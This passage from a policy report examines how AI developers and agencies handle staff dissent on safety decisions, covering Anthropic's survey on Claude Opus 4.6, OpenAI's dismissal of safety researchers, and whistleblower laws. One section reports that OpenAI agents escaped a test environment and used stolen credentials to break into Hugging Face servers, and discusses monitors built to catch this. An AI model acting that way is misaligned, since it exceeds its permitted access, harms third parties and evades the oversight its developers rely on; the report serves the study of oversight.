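| Date of the rules | July 2026 | July 2026 | April 2025 |
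| Who may file? | Staff whom the company asks; no rule on whom it must ask | Any staff member, named or anonymous | Any employee; no rule on anonymity |
| Who answers? | Nobody has to | The company investigates; staff can choose the recipient | The company investigates possible breaches; no rule for other concerns |
| Does the decision wait? | Approval comes after the comments, but an objection does not delay it | No rule | No rule |
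| What is kept? | No rule | The report and the findings | The company tracks possible breaches; no rule for other concerns |
| Who can read it? | The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust; no rule on publication | The recipients; the board gets quarterly updates; public notice is optional | No rule |

Other developers' early frameworks mostly had the same gap. Microsoft's February 2025 framework let employees report concerns about the framework and AI governance more broadly through existing company channels, anonymously if they wished. xAI promised in its draft from that month to allow anonymous reporting of noncompliance and to protect staff from retaliation. Google DeepMind and Amazon, also in February 2025, named the councils or senior leaders who would review a dangerous test result, but set out no procedure for staff who disagreed with the outcome.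 These provisions may have changed. Google DeepMind's framework has since reached version 3.1, and Meta has replaced its own with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

A company without a formal rule on dissent may still listen to its staff. Researchers at an AI developer can often message the person who made a decision and get a reply the same day, which is faster than any procedure at the NRC. A formal process might make such conversations more guarded. But informal discussion works best when everyone knows each other and can see the same evidence. Anthropic gave its growth as one reason for limiting the complete risk report to a smaller group, and that growth also makes it harder for a junior employee to reach the people who decide.

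## Staff disagreement at AI developers in practice

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 members of its staff whether the model could soon do the job of an entry-level researcher. Five gave answers that did not rule this out. This is one of the better documented cases of staff at an AI developer disagreeing over a safety determination. Much of the other public evidence comes from people who had already left, including three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, and most of it is about how a company behaves in general.

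### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research. It had previously relied more on set tasks. The system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, listed tasks such as training a language model and writing a compiler, followed by an "internal model use survey". By the time of Opus 4.6, the models did so well on most of these tasks that the results could no longer rule much out. The survey became the main evidence, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic showed it the survey questions under a nondisclosure agreement.

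The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks). Replacing an L4 was a lower bar than Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

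Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic then sent direct messages asking the five to clarify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or "had more pessimistic views upon reflection", meaning they now thought less of the model's abilities. Anthropic expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous. In its February risk report, the company wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

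That was not quite accurate. Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, although it thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested a more accurate summary: 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report. Asking the five to confirm the summary, as an NRC panel asks a filer to do, would probably have caught this mistake.

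Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low depended heavily on these 16 answers. The company reasoned that a model unable to replace its entry-level researchers could not automate AI research, and that AI research would be an early sign of what models could do in other sciences. METR thought the second claim was probably right but needed an argument to support it. It also pointed out that a model could speed up AI progress dramatically without automating everything, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

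### How much the survey could show

The answer options were the most serious problem. If 16 researchers each thought there was a 1 percent chance that the model would qualify, they would all answer "unlikely". They would give the same answer if they each thought the chance was 40 percent, though few people would then call the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

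Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had immediately answered "unlikely", 17 percent of the whole staff could still have disagreed, because there would then have been about a 5 percent chance of this result. METR also doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because it had found in earlier experiments that software developers often misjudge it.

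The survey's wording may also have nudged staff. They could see from the title which safety level was at stake, and they read in the opening that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor, but they all favored the same answer.

It was reasonable to ask the five what they meant, because the question was complicated and some disagreements turn out to be unintended, as happened in the SSHAC committee's workshops. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one. Correcting mistakes on only one side biases the result toward the other side, even when every correction is right.

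People may also find it harder to defend an unwelcome answer in a direct message than to select it in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, did not expect the model to be dangerous but saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure". He also noted that only 11 of the 16 had given a strong signal at first.

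METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use of Opus 4.6 had produced no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. If the five outlying answers were about the model, they were probably wrong, but the survey was still a weak basis for dismissing them.

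One advantage of the survey over the NRC's and NASA's procedures was that it asked people who might never have objected on their own. Answering a question takes a few minutes and doesn't require starting a dispute with a manager. Anthropic also disclosed the five initial answers when it could have published only the final count, but readers did not get any of the five people's reasoning in their own words. Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the risk report as well, but that document was not public, so outsiders could not tell whether the reviewer had objected to the survey.

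### Two warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Some months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

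The account of the warnings comes from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 29. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter, which cites The New York Times. If this account is right, the employees' concern reached senior people, unlike that of Thiokol's engineers. But the reported answer was about the schedule and did not address whether the monitoring was good enough. Someone would have had to find that out under a resolving channel.

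OpenAI later built new monitors and ran them on a replay of the incident. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, it announced that they had flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. This result supports the two employees, since it suggests that better monitoring could have caught the agents in time. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the monitors' builders knew about the breach and may have designed them to catch something like it.

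Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who led the October letter, had written to OpenAI before, and the lawmakers say the company's August 31 reply did not mention the warnings. Congress therefore seems to have learned of an important internal objection from a newspaper. The public account does not show whether the two employees wrote their warnings down, or whether OpenAI kept them with the test records.

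### The dismissal of three researchers

The most public dispute between an AI developer and its safety staff in 2026 was also connected to the Hugging Face breach. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the three published a four-page letter a week later. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

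Accounts differ on whom they addressed. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the recipients only as OpenAI's "various safety oversight groups". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the letter went to the company's leadership. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee would both fit the first description. The difference matters because only the committee oversees OpenAI's leaders.

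The two sides have given these accounts:

| Point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A pattern of misconduct that broke clear rules on sensitive information | Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests |
| Confidential information | They mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures | They never shared OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders |
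| Korbak's contact with METR | The company did not link the dismissals to it | OpenAI told Korbak, orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | No public explanation | OpenAI gave this as the reason; Wang had the access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it |
| Speaking out | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | The dismissals are making colleagues afraid to speak |

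OpenAI dismissed the three and gave the handling of sensitive information as the reason. At least one of them had a job that required talking to an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't check the accusation. It may have good reasons for withholding them, including the privacy of the people concerned and the risk of a lawsuit.

Some of the conflicting statements could be true at the same time. Constantin reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones. The company reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If company rules forbid such chats about work, the three may have broken a rule without revealing any secrets. The dispute is also harder to settle because the messages that could clear the researchers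 or confirm OpenAI's account may no longer exist.

Nothing public shows that OpenAI dismissed them for disputing a particular safety determination. Their letter mainly concerned OpenAI's ability to monitor its most advanced models and its work with outside evaluators. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to The Information, which had published an article on the subject on September 1. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and they stressed in the letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The dispute was probably more about what safety staff may tell outsiders than about whether a model was safe.

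The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI had a good reason for them, because the effect depends on what the remaining staff believe. Employees who know exactly which rule the three broke can follow it and go on objecting, but if they know only that safety researchers in contact with METR lost their jobs, they may decide to avoid METR. The letter described colleagues as "afraid to speak". Its writers presumably still had friends at the company, but they were arguing their own case. A survey of OpenAI's staff before and after October 1 would be much better evidence.

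Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". A case from 2024 is at least similar. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, citing The Information, reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. Two such episodes might suggest a habit of using information rules against safety staff. They might also reflect the nature of safety work, since people who study a company's risks handle sensitive material and have more reason than most colleagues to discuss it with outside experts. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how OpenAI treats similar breaches by product staff.

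### Congress and the outside assessors

The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Their letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Outsiders lack that information, so they cannot compare the three dismissals with any others.

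The lawmakers said OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and they also asked that the pause last until there was independent oversight.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. On November 16, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees and a way to resolve disputes.

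The second fear is harder to judge. Altman pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but many safety researchers consider the new program far more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the program falls short of the pledge. OpenAI could have restricted access for ordinary security reasons, however, so the restrictions do not show a connection to the dismissals.

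Assessors inside the company could make internal dissent easier to find, because an employee who doubts a test result could tell someone who does not report to OpenAI's managers. But after October, staff have an obvious reason to ask exactly what they may say to METR, and the program will be much more useful if they have the answer in writing.

### Resignations and open letters

Before 2026, the best-known public protest by AI developers' staff was "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from June 2024. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed it, some anonymously. VentureBeat printed the full text, in which they asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked for a culture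 of open criticism and protection for people who went public after other channels had failed.

The letter was about the conditions for dissent and did not challenge a finding about a particular model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for offering few details of what had gone wrong. The lack of detail does limit the letter's value as evidence about any one decision, but it is also what one would expect if the signers were right in their main complaint, that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving such details. Anthropic and OpenAI have since adopted rules that meet some of the letter's demands, such as Anthropic's anonymous reporting of breaches of its safety framework.

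That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the signers, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Such pressure could prevent objections from reaching anyone outside a meeting, even if staff were free to raise them there.

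Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and published his resignation letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from many connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, at the company and elsewhere. He left within days of the launch of Opus 4.6, but he named no model, test or release in the letter, and nothing in it suggests that he was protesting against that launch or the survey behind it.

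Two departures from OpenAI that came to light that month concerned more specific decisions. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that a researcher quit over the company's plan for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate users. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed the release of AI erotica. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Because the executive objected to one planned release, her case is closer to dissent from a deployment decision than anything in Sharma's letter. However, neither woman disputed whether a model had crossed a threshold for catastrophic harm.

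Resigning means giving up a job, so it is good evidence that someone cares, but when the letter is as general as Sharma's, it is poor evidence about any particular decision. An employee may leave because of one bad decision and describe the whole company, or may agree with every decision and dislike the overall direction. ABC15 linked the early 2026 exits at OpenAI and Anthropic to a tension between moving quickly and keeping robust safeguards. That is plausible for the group, but it does not explain why any one person left.

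### Inferring disagreement from what companies publish

The number of published disagreements is a bad measure of how often staff disagree. Suppose employees of one developer privately dispute 20 safety determinations and tell managers about ten, and the company publishes one. Employees of another developer dispute two and tell managers about both, and that company also publishes one. Each public record shows one disagreement, although the first developer has ten times as many as the second and half of them never reach a manager.

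Counting published disagreements can make the more open company look worse. Readers know about the five outlying answers on Opus 4.6 because Anthropic surveyed its staff and disclosed them. A developer that never asked its staff would have had nothing to disclose. If critics treat every published disagreement as a scandal, companies will learn to ask fewer people or to report only the final count.

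For the same reason, a system card that records no dissent doesn't show that everyone agreed. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs currently have sole control over how much outsiders hear about safety incidents. The labs have at least as much control over what the public learns about internal disagreements. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets outsiders request the NRC's files on dissent, doesn't apply to private companies.

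Public dissent is also probably skewed toward general objections. A departing researcher can usually write that a company is moving too fast without disclosing anything confidential. To show that a biology test underestimated a model's capabilities, the same person might have to describe the test, the results and the safeguards. Former staff are therefore least free to publish the objections that would help most in checking a safety determination, and readers can't tell from a series of vague letters whether there were many specific disagreements or very few.

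## Legal duties to receive, keep and protect internal objections

Federal law requires US agencies to keep their experts' written objections and lets outsiders request them. As private companies, AI developers have no such general duties, although California, Illinois and the European Union now regulate how they treat employees who raise safety concerns.

A hypothetical case shows how far each law goes. An evaluator at a large AI developer tests a new model and concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. The managers read the results and disagree. They follow the company's safety framework, write down their reasons and release the model without breaking any rule. The evaluator still thinks the decision is wrong and explains why in a memo to the managers. The law might forbid the company to punish the evaluator, require it to keep the memo, or ensure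 that some authority sees it.

### Records, requests and inspectors general

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately. An agency can destroy records only under a schedule that lists how long to keep each type and that the head of the National Archives has approved. A manager who rejects an objection therefore can't legally destroy the record of it before the schedule allows. Even an agency without a dissent procedure would have to keep a staff memo opposing a decision, though people sometimes dispute whether a particular email or note counts as a record.

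An agency normally has 20 working days to respond to a request under the Freedom of Information Act, but often takes much longer. Of the act's nine exemptions, the fifth matters most for dissent. It covers internal documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit, including advice that staff give while the agency is still deciding. Protecting this advice is meant to encourage staff to be frank.

A memo urging the agency not to issue a letter is typical of such advice. The agency can withhold the opinions in it but normally has to release any facts it can separate from them. Since 2016, the agency can withhold the memo only if it reasonably foresees some harm from releasing it, and it cannot use this privilege for records 25 years old or older. The privilege usually ends if the agency adopts the memo's reasoning as its own. Rejected advice therefore stays protected longer than advice the agency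 adopts, which makes dissents some of the easiest internal documents to withhold. Agencies may still choose to release them.

Inspectors general can read almost all of an agency's records, take complaints from its staff and report to Congress twice a year. They mostly stay out of technical disputes, but they can check whether a dissent procedure works, as the NRC's inspector general did in 2000 and 2010.

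The Freedom of Information Act has no counterpart at a private company, and the other two have only weak ones. Companies must keep tax records and documents relevant to a lawsuit, but no general law makes them record why they made a decision. A compliance office can investigate a complaint, but the company appoints and pays the people in it. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal memos, which is one way the evaluator's memo might become known outside the company. The possibility of such an order also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer that staff write less down.

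### Nuclear and aviation workers

Section 211 of the federal Energy Reorganization Act protects workers at private companies in the nuclear industry, and AIR21, a federal law from 2000, protects those in aviation.

| | Section 211 | AIR21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of companies that hold or seek NRC licences, of their contractors, and of Energy Department contractors | Employees of airlines and their contractors; since 2020, also those of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers |
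| What is protected | Reporting a suspected violation of nuclear safety law, refusing to take part in one, or testifying | Reporting a suspected violation of federal aviation safety rules to the employer or the government, or testifying |
| Deadline for a complaint to the Labor Department | 180 days | 90 days |
| Remedy | Reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal costs | The same |
| If the Labor Department is slow | The worker can go to federal court after a year | No similar right |

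Under both laws, the worker has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the worker without the report. Showing that the report contributed is much easier for the worker than proving what a manager was thinking.

Section 211 also lists the NRC as an employer, but that has done little to help the agency's staff. Michael Peck, the inspector who challenged the NRC over Diablo Canyon, later claimed under this law that the agency had retaliated against him. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against him because Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity from such claims. NRC and NASA employees have to rely mainly on the general whistleblower law for federal staff.

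Both industry laws are mainly about violations, which seems to exclude disputes like the evaluator's. This matters less in a nuclear plant because NRC rules cover the quality of the safety analysis itself, so an engineer who thinks a calculation is wrong can often reasonably believe that it also breaks a rule. The NRC also requires plant owners to find and correct problems that affect quality and to document the significant ones, and its inspectors read those files. A law can therefore make a private company keep a record of its staff's safety concerns. The AI laws are less specific, partly because regulators have written few technical rules for AI models.

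### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) gives special protection to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include expert-level help with a biological weapon, so the evaluator almost certainly qualifies. A product engineer who noticed the same problem probably would not. Late amendments narrowed the eligible group, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

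Everyone else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that law excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety testing, and protects only reports of legal violations. It would therefore not protect someone who objected to a lawful decision about a threshold.

SB 53 bars a developer from punishing a covered employee for telling certain people about a violation of the state's AI transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one or the other. The evaluator's protection depends on what they write in the memo. A memo with good evidence that the model would help someone make a weapon is probably covered. If the evaluator writes only that the tests were too weak to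 rule this out, the company could argue that the memo shows uncertainty rather than danger. Courts will have to decide which objections are protected, and many of the most useful ones will be borderline cases.

Under this section of the law, an employee can safely tell the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, or covered colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include outside evaluators, so the section would not obviously protect someone who took the same memo to an organisation like METR.

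Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

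This would get the evaluator's objection to the board even if every manager below it disagreed. But the quarterly report could arrive after the model's release, and SB 53 doesn't require the company to delay the release until then. The company also doesn't have to address the technical argument in its monthly update. It could probably comply by writing that it had investigated and decided to do nothing. SB 53 doesn't specify how long the company must keep the memo. Its five-year retention rule covers only information that a company removes from the safety documents it publishes.

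No authority would see the memo unless the evaluator sent it to one. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments for new models and send the state regular summaries about models they use internally, but neither kind of summary has to mention that staff disagreed. A report from the evaluator to the attorney general would be exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised, combined information about such reports once a year.

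SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for failing to follow it. These two provisions could matter more than the whistleblower section, because if a company promised in its framework to answer every objection in writing, the promise would become legally enforceable. Enforceability makes a dissent procedure more valuable, but it also gives companies a reason not to promise one.

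SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A detailed memo that nobody answered would make it harder for a company to defend its published assessment as reasonable. That would lead a careful company to answer memos properly, but it might lead a less careful one to discourage staff from writing them.

If a company retaliates, the employee can sue, and the burden of proof shifts to the employer much as it does for nuclear and aviation workers. This shift matters because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) make this point in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* about OpenAI's disputed dismissal of the safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. A judge can also block a punishment temporarily, and must consider its chilling effect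 on other covered employees when deciding.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, would do little for the evaluator, because the company would not have to keep the memo or send it to anyone. The act has no section on whistleblowers and doesn't require an internal channel. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed whistleblower protections from an earlier version.

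But the RAISE Act leaves employees' rights under other laws intact. LawAI considers New York's general whistleblower law broader than California's because it covers contractors and reports of serious dangers that break no law. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore be better protected than one in California, despite the gap in the AI law. The state's new AI office can also write rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office could consider asking developers to report unresolved staff disagreements, though nothing obliges it to.

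Illinois followed California more closely. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the law also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, is almost identical to California's law in its definition of a covered employee and its provisions for an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors.

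Illinois legislators left out California's rule on the burden of proof and specified that their act gives individuals no new right to sue. However, the state's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who in good faith tells a supervisor, a board member or a government agency about a practice that poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. That would cover the product engineer as well as the evaluator, provided each believed there was a real danger and not just a weak test.

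The secrecy rule for employee reports contains what looks like a drafting mistake. It exempts reports made under Section 30 of the act from public records requests, but Section 30 covers how the act fits with other laws, and the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A court would probably work out what the legislators meant, but an employee deciding whether to write to the state would reasonably want the error fixed.

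The main addition in Illinois is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It must report whether the developer substantially complied, identify any material deviations, and describe the state of the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

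An auditor might well find the evaluator's memo but would have no deviation to report, because the managers followed their framework. The law doesn't require auditors to judge whether a threshold decision was right. The audit covers only the section of the law on frameworks and transparency. A different section covers the anonymous channel, so an auditor could approve a company's compliance without checking whether the channel works. The company must keep the full audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but no similar rule applies to the memo.

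### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union, wherever they are based. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

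From the same date, the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People who work with a model's developer can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission's AI Office, which runs the tool, is supposed to tell them within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done.

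The directive covers breaches, so the evaluator faces a similar problem to the one under American law. But it defines a breach to include acts that defeat the purpose of a rule. The evaluator could argue that a badly mistaken threshold decision defeats the purpose of the duty to assess serious risks. That argument might fail if the managers had considered the evidence carefully. It is also unclear how much the directive would help someone working in San Francisco, because EU countries enforce it through their own national laws.

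The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, contains more detailed commitments. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, although it can send a shorter interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, and how the company decided to go ahead. It must also state whether outsiders' input informed the decision, but it doesn't have to state whether the company's own staff disagreed.

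The rules on records are more useful to the evaluator. Signers must keep a detailed description of their model tests and results for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and give this information to the AI Office on request. If the evaluator wrote a doubt into the test report, it would probably be kept for ten years, but the company might not have to keep a separate memo. The evaluator would therefore do better to put the objection in the report, if the managers allow it.

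New evidence could also reopen the decision. A signer has to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been seriously undermined. An evaluator who ran a better test after release might provide those grounds. The company would judge this first, but the AI Office could ask to see the evidence.

The Code also comes closest of these laws and codes to recognising internal dissent as such. Signers commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture", and the Code's listed signs of one include letting staff challenge decisions about serious risks, running anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and not retaliating against people who give authorities information about such risks that they reasonably believe is true. The last sign covers information about risks even where there is no breach, so it fits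 the evaluator better than the directive does. But these are only examples, and a company could claim to have a healthy culture without meeting every one.

When the Commission published the final Code, the experts who led the drafting identified whistleblower protection as a gap in the law and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office. The Commission has since built one, but an official who receives the evaluator's report must still decide whether a disagreement about test results is a possible breach.

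### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law to protect AI whistleblowers. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on May 15, 2025. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. More than a year later, LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, listed no further action. Outside support for the bill includes a letter from 22 whistleblower and AI groups, according to the Office of Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

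The bill would protect people who report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Because it covers such failures, it would help the evaluator more than a law limited to violations, since a company that wrongly decides a model is below a threshold can leave out safeguards the model needs. The bill would probably still not protect someone who could show only that the tests were inadequate. It addresses retaliation, so it would not require the company to keep or answer the memo.

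A broader bill, introduced on October 9, 2026, would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). It would cover many technology companies, but a lawful decision that an expert considers mistaken is not obviously wrongdoing. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

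## Measuring how much dissent programs are used and trusted

Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News in March 2026 that each year the agency makes thousands of decisions and receives about ten or fewer filings through its two dissent programs combined. The low number of filings could mean that NRC staff rarely disagree, that they settle most disagreements by talking, or that they are afraid to file.

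### What the counts include

The table gives the published figures. All of them come from POGO's 2020 comparison of six federal agencies, except King's.

| Program | Filings | What one filing is |
|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Almost 15 a year, 2010–2018 | An objection to one draft document |
| NRC DPO | Just over 3 a year, 2010–2018 | A challenge to a position the agency has adopted |
| Both NRC programs | About 10 a year or fewer, according to King in 2026 | Either of the above |
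| NASA Formal Dissent | No agency-wide total; at least two reached the Administrator | A disagreement that someone takes to higher management |
| NASA Safety Reporting System | At least 808 from 1987 to 2020, almost 25 a year | An anonymous report of a hazard, whether or not anyone disagrees about it |
| Energy Department DPO | No figure | A technical concern about environment, safety or health |
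| State Department Dissent Channel | Usually 5 to 10 a year | A message to the Secretary of State's policy staff |

NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, a poster for staff, charts the agency's yearly filings of non-concurrences (from 2007 to 2019) and differing professional opinions (DPOs). The scales stop at 25 non-concurrences and ten DPOs, so even the busiest years had few filings.

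The two NRC averages add up to about 18 filings a year, so use has fallen by at least 40 percent since 2010–2018. This may be because staff have become more afraid to file or because managers have become better at listening. Since 2018 the agency has also tried to settle more disputes before anyone files, which would lower the count without discouraging dissent.

NASA had no central record of dissents when POGO asked. Its centers have been required to keep lists since 2020, so headquarters could now add them up. The lack of a figure for the Energy Department is especially unfortunate because its program is open to more than 95,000 contractor staff as well as 14,000 federal employees.

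The number of filings is also a poor measure of how much a program is used. More than 1,000 State Department employees signed a message in 2017 against President Trump's first travel ban, but it would count as one filing. Michael Peck's dispute over Diablo Canyon would count twice at the NRC, because he filed a non-concurrence and then a DPO. A count based on public files would also miss some cases. For example, NRC staff put the objection about how inspectors screen their findings in a non-public enclosure to their paper.

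### Two organisations that both report four

Two organisations, Alder and Birch, could each report four filings in a year even if 40 serious disagreements about safety arose at Alder and only four at Birch. Staff would have filed a tenth of the disagreements at Alder and all of them at Birch.

An outsider would need more data to tell them apart:

- how many people seriously disagreed with a safety determination, from a confidential survey of everyone who worked on one
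- what the people who didn't file did instead, and why
- how many determinations each organisation made, and how many experts reviewed them
- how the filed cases ended, and what later happened to the filers

The survey would probably help most, even if some people were too frightened to answer it honestly. If it missed half of Alder's 36 unfiled disagreements, it would still reveal 22 disagreements, including the four that were filed.

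But a low filing rate isn't necessarily bad. Alder might be an excellent place to disagree if 30 of the 36 objectors who didn't file had persuaded their managers in conversation, but it would be a dangerous one if 30 had kept quiet to protect a promotion. The survey therefore has to cover what people did instead of filing.

The NRC's review of its own programs, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), also concluded that the number of filings does not measure effectiveness, because filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Harrison also thought that nobody could measure how often staff settle disagreements in their ordinary work. That seems too pessimistic, because a yearly survey could give a rough estimate.

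### Surveys of all NRC staff

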